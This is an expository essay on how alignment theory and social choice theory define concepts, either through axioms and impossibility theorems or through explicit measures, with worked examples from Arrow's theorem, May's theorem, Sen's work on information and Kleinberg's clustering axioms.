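# Desiderata and impossibility results versus constructive definitions in alignment theory

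## What are the two strategies, and what does each produce?

Alignment theory is the part of AI safety research that uses mathematical and philosophical models to study how AI systems could reliably do what people want. Many of its central terms come from ordinary speech. Researchers want an AI system to be "corrigible", meaning roughly that it tolerates or helps with its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They also want it to have "low impact", meaning that it does its job without large side effects. Someone has to define these ideas exactly before engineers can program them or mathematicians can prove anything about them.

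Researchers commonly use two strategies to define concepts in alignment theory. They can list the properties that a good definition must have and then test whether anything has them all, or they can write down an explicit formula or procedure and study what it does. Both strategies are older than AI. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, has used them at least since Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, and alignment theory takes much of its vocabulary from that field.

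### Agents, rewards and utilities

An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, and in AI it is usually a program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to actions. A deterministic policy maps each state to a single action, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a number called a reward after each action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many versions give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ add up to r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃, so an agent with γ close to 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

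A reward scores a single step, whereas a utility function scores whole outcomes, giving higher numbers to those the agent prefers. In *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Briggs (2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An act that yields an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise an outcome worth 2, has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose it over an act that is certain to yield an outcome worth 4.

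Alignment theorists often model advanced AI systems as agents of this kind. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues did so in *Corrigibility* (2015), and noted that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the agent's preferences.

### Properties and constructions

A desideratum is a property that a good definition or design should have. People often state desiderata loosely, as in "the agent should not manipulate its programmers". An axiom is a desideratum stated exactly enough to use in a proof. Outside this field, "axiom" often means a self-evident truth, but it doesn't mean that here. Mazur (2023), in *Notes in Preparation for a Course in Axiomatic Reasoning*, writes that the axioms of utility theory in economics act more as "desiderata which may or may not be realizable". Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*,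 treats axioms as properties that people may find desirable in some contexts, and says that none is beyond question.

A constructive definition gives a formula or procedure for obtaining the thing it defines. If the result is a number, the definition is a measure. For example, *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021) uses several measures of what a person is due when *n* people with equal claims divide a set of items. The proportional share is the value of all the items to that person, divided by *n*. The maximin share is the most value the person can secure by sorting the items into *n* bundles and receiving the worst one.

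Sometimes a construction and a list of properties define the same thing, but proving this takes a theorem. Mazur's example is the prime numbers. A prime is a whole number greater than one that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers. It is also a whole number greater than one that divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. (Six fails this test because it divides 4 × 9 = 36 but neither 4 nor 9.) Mathematicians may take either statement as the definition and prove the other. The choice matters because the second statement carries over to number systems far more general than the whole numbers.

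### Five kinds of result

At minimum, such research produces a list of desiderata. Its proponents claim that each item is worth wanting and usually also that the items together are enough. A clearly good design that lacks one of the items counts against the list, and so does a trivial satisfier, which is a useless rule that meets every item. For example, suppose we require only that a voting rule be anonymous (it does not matter who cast which ballot) and monotonic (extra support never turns a winner into a loser). This list is missing something, because a rule that ignores the ballots and always elects the first candidate listed meets both requirements.

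Researchers often also test particular proposals against the list. The result is a set of claims that specific proposals violate specific items. A critic can refute such a claim by showing that the violation does not occur. A new proposal that meets the whole list would not refute any of them, since other proposals might work even if the tested ones fail. Many possibilities can remain untested even in a simple case. Three voters choosing between two options can fill in their ballots in eight ways. A voting rule assigns to each of the eight a win for one option, a win for the other or a tie, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. We would learn little about the rest by finding fault with a dozen of them.

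An impossibility theorem proves that nothing in a stated class satisfies all of a given set of axioms. Since a correct proof rules out counterexamples, critics challenge the theorem's relevance instead, arguing that an axiom is stronger than the desideratum behind it or that the class leaves out the designs that matter.

The formula for an explicit measure can't be true or false on its own. But anyone who calls the resulting number "fair share" or "impact" is claiming that it tracks what people mean by those words, and any case where it doesn't is evidence against that claim. Two measures can also disagree. If two people both want a single indivisible object, each person's proportional share is half the object's value, while each person's maximin share is zero, because one of the two bundles must be empty.

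A characterisation theorem combines the two strategies by proving that exactly one rule or measure, or one family of them, satisfies a given set of axioms. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem is a standard example. In Grossi's version, which assumes two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral (it treats the options alike), monotonic and resolute (it always names a single winner).

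Three voters are enough to show the main step of the proof. Suppose that two prefer *x*, one prefers *y*, and the rule elects *y*. By neutrality, *x* must win when two voters prefer *y* and one prefers *x*. If one supporter of *y* then switches to *x*, *x* still wins by monotonicity. But two voters now prefer *x* and one prefers *y*, as at the start, so by anonymity *y* must win. This contradiction shows that the rule cannot favour the minority.

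Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, also discusses checking whether the axioms in such theorems are independent. May's axioms are independent, since dropping any one of them would allow other rules. Without anonymity, one voter could dictate the result; without neutrality, the rule could always elect *x*; without monotonicity, the minority could win; and without resoluteness, every vote could end in a tie.

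### One object and two equal claims

A small example shows how most of these results arise. Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible object. The desiderata of treating equals equally and wasting nothing both seem hard to dispute. They might be stated as the following axioms.

- Equal treatment: if swapping the two people leaves the description of the case unchanged, swapping them must also leave the outcome unchanged.
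- No waste: somebody gets the object.

There are three definite outcomes: Ann gets the object, Bob gets it, or nobody does. Swapping Ann and Bob swaps the first two outcomes, so only the third satisfies equal treatment, and the no-waste axiom rules that out. So no rule that names a definite outcome satisfies both axioms. Grossi gives the same result in voting form, where no rule for two voters and two options is anonymous, neutral and resolute.

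One way out is to drop a requirement. Ann and Bob could leave the object in a cupboard, which treats them equally but wastes it, or they could agree that Ann always goes first. A milder option is to weaken a requirement. Economists who study fair division often ask only for "envy-freeness up to one good", which means that nobody would envy another person's bundle once one item was removed from it. With only one object, every allocation meets this weaker requirement, even giving the object to Ann every time, because removing it from her bundle leaves nothing to envy.

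Another way to avoid the conflict is to restrict the cases the rule covers. If there are two equally valuable objects, each person gets one. May's theorem relies on a similar restriction to an odd number of voters, who cannot split evenly between two options.

Added information can also help if it distinguishes one person's claim from the other's. For example, it might show that Ann would use the object every day and Bob once a year. *On the fair division of a random object* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019) describes a case in which such information benefits both people. Ann much prefers oranges and Bob much prefers apples, and tomorrow one fruit will arrive, an orange or an apple with equal probability. If each values the favourite fruit at 10 and the other at 2, cutting the fruit in half gives each an expected 3, while giving it whole to whoever likes it more gives each an expected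 5.

The remaining way out is to allow a lottery, which enlarges the set of outcomes the theorem covered. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) makes the general point that exact fairness is impossible if allocations must be deterministic, but randomisation makes strong forms of it achievable. Suppose Ann gets the object with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*. No waste requires *p* + *q* = 1, and equal treatment requires *p* = *q*, so both are one half. Exactly one lottery now satisfies the axioms that contradicted each other before, so the impossibility result becomes a characterisation.

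Someone following the constructive strategy could have started with a procedure, such as tossing a fair coin and giving the object to the winner. Each person's expected share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The rule is easy to carry out, and it extends to *n* people by drawing one name from *n*. Babaioff and colleagues distinguish fairness before the draw (*ex ante*) from fairness after it (*ex post*), and they consider a single draw in which the winner gets two equally valuable items. Each person's expected share is again one half, but the result is plainly unfair because each could have received one item. A good rule therefore also needs a property that concerns the final allocation, which the two axioms missed and which became obvious only when a concrete procedure was applied to a slightly different case.

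Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) applied impossibility theorems from this field to AI systems that make decisions about human lives. According to these theorems, any complete ranking of populations must violate at least one strong moral intuition. Eckersley rejected both giving up one of the intuitions and restricting the cases on the grounds that present systems act only on a small scale. Learning the ranking from human feedback does not avoid the problem either, if the learned ranking is still complete.

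Eckersley preferred to let the system's objective leave some comparisons open. Like the lottery, this widens the range of permissible answers. The theorems rely on a cycle in which the axioms make B better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. At least two of these comparisons must stay open, because if only the comparison between A and C is open, the other two still imply that C is better than A.

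### What the early alignment papers established

The early work on corrigibility and impact produced failed candidates and conjectures, but no proof that every proposal must fail. Soares and colleagues did prove theorems, but only about particular ways of combining two utility functions, one for normal operation and one for shutting down. They wrote that, of the proposals they examined, "none have yet been demonstrated to satisfy all" of their desiderata. Their most general negative statement was that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of the kind they studied would work.

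Victoria Krakovna, who researches impact measures, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that it is "probably not possible" for such a measure to be useful and also independent of what humans value. She credited the point to another researcher, Rohin Shah. This was an informed opinion, and nobody in the conversation offered a proof.

General theorems came later, such as Eckersley's, which concern ranking populations and do not address corrigibility or impact measures. When several candidates have failed, it is still reasonable for a researcher to look for another, but a theorem is a reason to stop searching within the class it covers and to reconsider the axioms or the class.

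### Usable understanding

A result provides usable understanding if it changes what researchers try next, if they can apply it to a new case, or if they can compute it. The proof about Ann and Bob gives researchers nothing to compute, but anyone who has seen it will stop looking for a cleverer way to name a winner and start thinking about lotteries or better information.

An explicitly defined measure can still be impractical to compute. Finding a person's maximin share is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Babaioff and colleagues therefore introduced the truncated proportional share, which is never smaller than the maximin share and is quick to calculate. It is the largest number *t* such that, after capping every item's value at *t*, the total divided by the number of people equals *t*. If four people share five items, and one of them values the items at 2, 3, 4, 5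 and 6, that person's proportional share is 20 ÷ 4 = 5. Their truncated share is 4.5, because capping the last two values at 4.5 gives (2 + 3 + 4 + 4.5 + 4.5) ÷ 4 = 4.5.

The proportional share is the easiest of the three measures to calculate, but that does not prove it is the right one. In Ann and Bob's case, each person's share would be half of an object that cannot be split.

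## What did Arrow's theorem show, and what did social choice theory build after it?

May's theorem makes majority voting look like the obvious rule for two options, but with three options, majority voting may not produce a ranking. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C as follows.

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Majority preferences can form a cycle. If voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each option loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785. In practice, it means that whoever sets a committee's agenda can choose the result. If the committee votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with A against C makes B the winner.

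Condorcet and most others who worked on the problem before 1950 studied the properties of particular voting procedures. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, instead began with properties that a procedure might need and asked which procedures have them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

### The five conditions

Arrow considered a finite group of people and a fixed set of options. Each person has a ranking, possibly with ties, that is complete (it compares every two options) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). A list of everyone's rankings is a profile. An aggregation rule turns each profile into a social preference, and Arrow's conditions on such a rule now usually take this form:

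- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the social preference is always complete and transitive, so it never contains a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone ranks x against y in the same way in two profiles, society also ranks x against y in the same way in both.
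- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society shares in every profile, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five if there are at least three options and at least two people. (Authors who list four conditions usually build social ordering into one of the others or into the definition of a rule.)

Testing rules one by one is even less practical here than with two options. There are 13 ways to rank three options when ties count, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A rule that meets the first two conditions assigns one of the 13 rankings to each profile, so there are 13²¹⁹⁷ such rules, a number with 2,448 digits.

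### The proof

A group is decisive if society strictly prefers x to y whenever all its members do, for any x and y and whatever everyone else prefers. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto. The proof shows that it contains smaller and smaller decisive groups.

The first step is to show that a group that gets its way on one pair of options, against everyone else, gets its way on every pair. Suppose that in one profile society prefers A to B because a group does, even though everyone outside the group prefers B. By independence, the group gets its way in every profile that divides people on A and B like this. Now take a profile in which the members rank A, B, C in that order, while everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C in any order. Society prefers A to B because the group gets its way, and B to C because everybody does. By transitivity, it prefers A to C. Since the outsiders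 could rank A and C either way, independence implies that society prefers A to C whenever the members do. Similar profiles cover the other pairs, so the group is decisive.

The second step shrinks the group. Take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Let the first part rank A, B, C, let the second rank B, C, A, and let anyone outside the group rank C, A, B. This is Condorcet's cycle with groups in place of single voters. Both parts prefer B to C, so society does too.

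If society also prefers A to C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else, so that part is decisive by the first step. If not, society ranks C at least as high as A. Since it ranks B above C, it must prefer B to A. Only the second part has that preference, so the second part is decisive. In both cases a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

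Grossi uses the same cyclical profile in a slightly different proof, which shows that the overlap of two decisive groups is itself decisive. He also points out that the theorem can serve as a characterisation of dictatorships as the only rules that turn every profile into a social ranking while satisfying Pareto and independence.

Arrow's theorem depends on all five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the rules that become possible when one of them is dropped.

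| Condition given up | A rule that satisfies the other four |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences (explained below) |
| Social ordering | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | A fixed ranking that ignores what people want |
| Independence | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | Copying one person's ranking |

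Weakening one of Arrow's conditions may achieve less than hoped. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard examined rules for which strict social preference is transitive but indifference need not be. He proved that under Arrow's other conditions there must be an "oligarchy", a group whose members get their way when they agree and can each veto any strict social preference.

### What independence excludes

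Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving points for each place on a ballot. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Then A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so B is ahead. If the two voters switch to B, A, C, then A gains 2 points and leads by 8 to 7. This violates independence, because the social ranking of A against B has reversed even though no voter changed their own ranking of the two.

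The example also shows why someone might want the condition. If the two voters' true ranking is B, A, C, they can make B win by falsely ranking A last. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people. The political scientist Iain McLean has defended independence by arguing that giving it up leads to "gross manipulability".

However, independence excludes information that can be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow describes an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To know whether either envies the other, we need to know whether they would prefer to swap baskets. The swap is a third option, so a rule that satisfies independence cannot consider those preferences when comparing the present allocation with a different alternative. It therefore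 cannot favour an allocation for being free of envy.

### The pessimism that followed

Arrow's theorem discouraged welfare economists, who judge how good different policies or states of society are for the people in them. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen quotes William Baumol's 1965 remark that statements about the significance of welfare economics had "an ill-concealed resemblance to obituary notices". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1998) recalled that the theorem had long seemed an insurmountable obstacle. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that the theorem made government by the will of the people an incoherent idea.

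Part of the problem predated the theorem. Earlier welfare economists had followed the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in adding up different people's utilities. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing utilities between people had no scientific basis. According to Sen, the "new welfare economics" of the 1940s kept only the Pareto criterion, by which a change is an improvement if everyone gains. This criterion can't be used to judge a change when one person gains and another loses, as happens with most policies. Economists wanted a way to judge those cases too, and Arrow proved that no method based only on individuals' rankings could do so while meeting his conditions.

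### Restricting the preferences

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line, such as from the lowest tax rate to the highest, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.

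The Encyclopedia entry on Arrow illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks hot, warm, cold. Mama ranks cold, warm, hot. Baby ranks warm, hot, cold. Warm beats both alternatives by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by the same margin, so the social ranking is warm, hot, cold. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, Baby.

With three options on a line, single-peaked voters never put the middle option last. In Condorcet's example, each option is somebody's last choice, so none can go in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests confirming this by checking every possible order of the options on the line.

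Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik later identified necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent majority decisions, but Sen says that many real situations would violate them. For example, suppose that three selfish people must divide a cake of six slices, and their options are (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4). The second and third people prefer (0, 4, 2) to (4, 2, 0). The first and third prefer (2, 0, 4) to (0, 4, 2). The first and second prefer (4, 2, 0) to (2, 0, 4), so the majority preferences form a cycle. Welfare economics is largely about who gets what, so restricting preferences helps it less than it helps the theory of elections.

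### Majority rule and utilitarianism

May's theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility by considering only two options. Its axioms also show which properties other voting rules lack. For example, giving some voters extra weight violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to convict a defendant violates neutrality because it treats conviction and acquittal differently, although the presumption of innocence may justify the difference.

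The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about utilitarianism in 1955. He assumed that each person, and society as well, maximises expected utility when choosing between lotteries over outcomes, and that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

In outline, the proof starts from the indifference assumption, which implies that society's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. A fifty-fifty lottery between two outcomes gives each person the average of that person's two utilities, and it must give society the average of its two. The function that turns individual utilities into social utility therefore has to preserve averages. When the lotteries supply enough combinations of utilities, only a weighted sum plus a constant does so.

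Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's. Harsanyi kept each person's utility function fixed, so he needed no condition linking one profile of preferences to another. He also used preferences about risk, which Arrow's rankings of options leave out. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weight given to each person's utility, and anyone who wants equal weights must still decide how one person's units of utility compare with another's.

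Harsanyi's assumptions are also open to dispute. If Ann and Bob's single object is worth 1 to each of them and their utilities have equal weight, the expected total is 1 whether Ann gets the object outright or they toss a coin for it. Harsanyi's society is therefore indifferent between the two options, even though only the coin toss treats Ann and Bob equally. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967.

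### Richer information

Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function and then asked how much of the information in the numbers a rule may use. If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. If it is cardinal, the relative sizes of the differences matter too, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Either kind of utility may or may not be comparable between people.

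In 1970 Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities, which measure how strongly each person feels, if the utilities of different people can't be compared. Suppose policy X gives Ann a utility of 9 and Bob 2, while policy Y gives Ann 5 and Bob 4. Without a common scale, we can't tell whether Ann's loss of 4 in moving from X to Y is larger than Bob's gain of 2.

The two policies show why. Without comparisons between people, a rule has to give the same answer when we change the unit and zero point of Ann's numbers or Bob's. Subtracting 5 from Ann's numbers and dividing by 4 turns 9 and 5 into 1 and 0. Subtracting 2 from Bob's and dividing by 2 turns 2 and 4 into 0 and 1. Rescaling can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. A third option could have shown whether the gap between X and Y was large or small for that person, but independence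 prevents the rule from using one. So the rule can use only the fact that Ann prefers X and Bob prefers Y, which is already in Arrow's rankings. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) states the general result that, under independence and an unrestricted domain, cardinal utilities without comparisons are equivalent to ordinal ones.

Being able to compare how well off people are makes more difference than measuring each person's preferences precisely. If we can say who is better off than whom, but not by how much, we can use the maximin rule, which ranks policies by the utility of the worst-off person. Bob is worst off under both policies, with 2 under X and 4 under Y, so the rule chooses Y. Changing the four utility numbers without changing their order gives the same answer. The rule meets Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, because it ranks every set of policies without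 cycles, respects unanimous preferences, compares two policies using only the utilities under those two, and has no dictator.

The utilitarian rule chooses X instead, because 9 + 2 is greater than 5 + 4. It needs more information than the maximin rule. If we relabel Ann's 9 as 6, all four levels stay in the same order, but the totals become 8 for X and 9 for Y, so the utilitarian choice switches to Y. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that utilitarians have to compare differences in utility across people, while the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off member requires comparisons of levels.

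Meeting Arrow's conditions does not make maximin a good rule. Under maximin, a tiny gain for Bob justifies a huge loss for Ann, as long as Bob remains the worse off.

Some comparisons between people's well-being seem easy to make. Sen gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans. We can accept this without an exact scale for everybody's happiness. Sen shows that such partial comparisons are often enough for a decision. He also prefers to compare what people are able to do and be, rather than their mental states.

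Many theorists once thought Arrow's theorem proved that comparisons between people were necessary. According to Baccelli, most now think they are sufficient for escaping the impossibility but not necessary, because dropping independence also works. Two rules that drop it are the Borda count, which needs no utilities, and relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities so that their best option scores 1 and their worst 0, then adds them up. Baccelli replies that these rules bring in comparisons of another kind. The Borda count, for example, compares people by how many options each ranks below a given one. This seems to me an accurate account of how the rules work, but it stretches "comparison" well beyond what Robbins objected to.

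Other information can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem describes a rule in which people grade each option, for example as "good" or "poor", and society ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets versions of Arrow's conditions that refer to grades instead of rankings. The rule depends on people using the grades in roughly the same way. If their standards may differ without limit, a similar impossibility result holds.

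Sen also used axioms to construct measures. A headcount of poor people does not change when the poorest become poorer. Sen derived an alternative from five axioms: P = H × [I + (1 − I) × G]. H is the share of the population below the poverty line, I is the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of that line, and G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated only among the poor.

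Suppose two people in a population of ten are poor, with incomes of 4 and 8, and the poverty line is 10. Then H = 0.2, I = 0.4 and G = 1/6, so P = 0.1. If the poorer person loses 1 and the other poor person gains 1, H and I stay the same, but G rises to 1/4 and P to 0.11. Sen later preferred a variation by Anthony Shorrocks, so even a measure derived from axioms could be improved.

### How close possibility lies to impossibility

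In his lecture Sen also argued that impossibility theorems are less alarming than they look. If many rules satisfy a list of axioms, the list does not determine which one to use. To single out one rule, we have to keep adding axioms until only that rule is left. Sen calls this "brinkmanship", since one more axiom may rule out that last rule too.

An example with three voters and two options shows this. As calculated earlier, there are 6,561 possible rules if ties are allowed. Requiring a single winner leaves 256. Neutrality reduces these to 16, because the result for any set of ballots fixes the result for the reversed ballots. Anonymity leaves 4, and monotonicity leaves only majority rule. Suppose the vote is about building a road, and one voter's house is in the way. Letting that voter veto the road sounds reasonable, but majority rule doesn't allow it, so adding the veto as an axiom leaves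 no rule.

This does not show that the theory of voting is unsound. By the same reasoning, any full axiomatic derivation of a single rule must be close to an impossibility result. Sen concludes that the real issue is "the reach and reasonableness of the axioms". The number of impossibility theorems in a field is therefore weak evidence about whether the field is sound.

I find this persuasive, but it does not make every impossibility harmless. The veto is easy to give up because it plainly conflicts with treating voters alike. Arrow's conditions looked mild even together, until a proof showed that they conflict. Someone who considers all five indispensable still has a problem that Sen's argument about brinkmanship does not solve. His work on information helps more, because it gives a reason to doubt that rankings were an adequate starting point.

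### Did the theorem cause the constructions?

Several of the constructions came before Arrow's theorem, so the theorem did not prompt them. Nicholas of Cusa proposed a version of the Borda count in the fifteenth century, and Borda presented his own in 1781. Bentham published his utilitarian theory in 1789. Black's result on single-peaked preferences appeared in 1948, two years before Arrow's first paper on the theorem.

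May and Harsanyi published soon after Arrow, but that alone does not show that they depended on his theorem. May used Arrow's method of imposing axioms on a rule, but his characterisation of majority rule for two options would have been just as interesting if Arrow's conditions had been compatible. Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory, which did not come from Arrow. But Sen describes Harsanyi's paper as standing against the pessimistic literature that followed Arrow, so the theorem at least affected how people received Harsanyi's paper.

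The case that Arrow's theorem led to later work is strongest for Sen's work on information. He started from the theorem and changed one assumption at a time. Without it, it is hard to see why anyone would have asked whether cardinal utilities suffice when they can't be compared between people, let alone guessed that the answer was no. Sen's remedy was partly a return to comparing people's utilities, as Bentham had done and economists had stopped doing in the 1930s. Sen added an exact account of which comparisons each rule needs.

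The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice suggests that Arrow's axiomatic method is now more influential than his theorem, and that the typical result in formal work is a characterisation. Arrow introduced the method and the theorem together, so their effects are hard to separate. The theorem may have slowed some of the constructive work. In Sen's account, the gloom it produced overshadowed Arrow's own programme of developing a workable social choice theory, and twenty years passed between Arrow's first paper and the book in which Sen set out his alternative.

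## When does an impossibility belong to the concept, and when to the way it was formalised?

Arrow's conflict disappears if a rule can compare how well off different people are, so it came at least partly from Arrow's decision to start with rankings. Any impossibility theorem is about a formal version of an idea, and the conflict may come from the idea itself or from the way it was formalised. Clustering, the sorting of data points into groups, is a good case for studying the difference because researchers have reworked its best-known impossibility theorem for more than twenty years.

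A shop might cluster its customers by what they buy. The input is a set of points with a distance between each pair, and the output is a partition, which puts each point in exactly one cluster.

### Kleinberg's three axioms

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proposes three axioms for a clustering function, which is a rule that takes the distances between points and returns one partition.

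- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every partition of the points, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- Consistency: the partition stays the same if no distance within a cluster grows and no distance between clusters shrinks.

Kleinberg proved that no function satisfies all three. The proof relies on the fact that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return both a partition and a refinement of it (a partition formed only by splitting the original's clusters).

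To see why, take four points A, B, C and D. Suppose the function puts all four in one cluster for some set of distances, the smallest of which is 1. Consistency then requires it to do the same whenever every distance is at most 1. Suppose also that it returns the pairs {A, B} and {C, D} for another set of distances, where those within the pairs are at least 1 and those between them are at most 5. Consistency then requires it to return the same pairs whenever the distances within them are at most 1 and those between them are at least 5.

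If the distances within the pairs are 0.1 and the others are 1, nothing exceeds 1, so the function returns a single cluster. Multiplying every distance by ten gives 1 within the pairs and 10 between them, so the function returns the two pairs, which violates scale invariance. (Other starting numbers may require a wider gap than the one between 0.1 and 1.) Richness requires the function to return each partition for some set of distances, so the three axioms conflict.

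Any two of the three axioms are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single-linkage, which starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. Each of the following stopping rules satisfies two axioms and violates the third.

| When single-linkage stops | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| When a fixed number of clusters remains | Richness |
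| When the next join would span more than a fixed distance | Scale invariance |
| When the next join would span more than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

The last violation is the least obvious. With three points on a line at 0, 3 and 10 and a fraction of a quarter, the limit is 2.5, so no points join. Moving the third point to 20 raises the limit to 5, so the first two points join, even though the only distances that changed were between clusters, and they grew.

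### Scoring partitions instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David's *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) argued that the impossibility came largely from Kleinberg's choice of what to axiomatise. It considered clustering-quality measures, which score a partition given the distances between points. For these measures, scale invariance means that rescaling the distances leaves the score unchanged. Richness means that every partition scores best for some distances, except the two trivial ones that put all the points together or each point in its own cluster. Consistency means that a partition's score does not get worse when its clusters tighten or move apart.

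Ackerman and Ben-David proved that these axioms are compatible by constructing measures that satisfy them. One of these measures, Weakest Link, starts from the routes between two points in the same cluster that pass only through points of that cluster. The link between the two points is the length of the longest step on the route whose longest step is shortest. The score is the largest link within any cluster, divided by the shortest distance between points in different clusters. Lower scores are better.

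Four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6. The partition {0, 1}, {5, 6} has the best score, 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Splitting the second pair to get {0, 1}, {5}, {6} gives 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The partition {0, 1, 5}, {6} scores 4 ÷ 1 = 4, because any route from 1 to 5 includes a step of 4.

Rescaling the distances does not change the score, since it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. Tightening the clusters or moving them apart never raises it. Richness holds because, for any non-trivial partition, we can set the distances within its clusters to 1 and those between them to 10. That partition then scores 0.1, and every other non-trivial partition scores at least 1.

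The translation gives up part of the original consistency axiom. If the point at 1 moves to 0.1, the first pair becomes tighter and further from the second. The score for the two pairs improves from 0.25 to 1 ÷ 4.9, or about 0.20, as the new axiom requires. But the score for {0, 0.1}, {5}, {6} improves from 1 to 0.1, making it the best partition. Kleinberg's axiom would have required the two pairs to remain the output, while Ackerman and Ben-David's requires only that they not score worse than before.

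This does not help someone who has to choose a partition. Choosing the one with the best score is itself a clustering function, so Kleinberg's theorem applies to it. The theorem still holds without the two trivial partitions if there are at least four points, because {A, B}, {C}, {D} still refines {A, B}, {C, D}. Any measure that satisfies the translated axioms must therefore sometimes lead to choices that violate the original consistency axiom. Ackerman and Ben-David argue that this is harmless, since a change that improves one partition may reasonably improve another even more.

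They also found that the three translated axioms admit bad measures. For example, a measure could double the score whenever two particular points are in different clusters. They excluded such measures by adding a fourth axiom, similar to anonymity in voting, under which the score can't depend on which point is which.

### Repairs that still choose a partition

Reza Zadeh and Shai Ben-David kept clustering functions but fixed the number of clusters in advance. They required only that the function be able to return every partition into that number of clusters. Two different partitions with the same number of clusters never refine each other, so Kleinberg's contradiction doesn't arise, and single-linkage that stops at the fixed number satisfies all the axioms. But users often don't know how many clusters to ask for.

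Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn proposed a different repair in *Clustering Redemption Beyond the Impossibility of Kleinberg's Axioms* (2018). They considered Ackerman and Ben-David's consistency too weak because it allows a different partition to become the best. Their version requires the best partition to stay the same unless the best number of clusters changes. They find that number with the "elbow method", which picks the k with the largest ratio OPTₖ₋₁ ÷ OPTₖ, where OPTₖ is the lowest value of the clustering objective for any partition into k clusters. At this k, going from k − 1 to k clusters reduces the objective by the largest proportion.

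For single-linkage, the cost is the total length of the links that hold the clusters together. With points at 0, 1, 5 and 6, the cost is 6 for one cluster, 2 for two and 1 for three. The ratios are 6 ÷ 2 = 3 for two clusters and 2 ÷ 1 = 2 for three, so two is the best number. After the second point moves to 0.1, the costs are 6, 1.1 and 0.1, and the ratios are about 5.5 and 11. Three is now the best number, so the function may return a clustering other than the two pairs.

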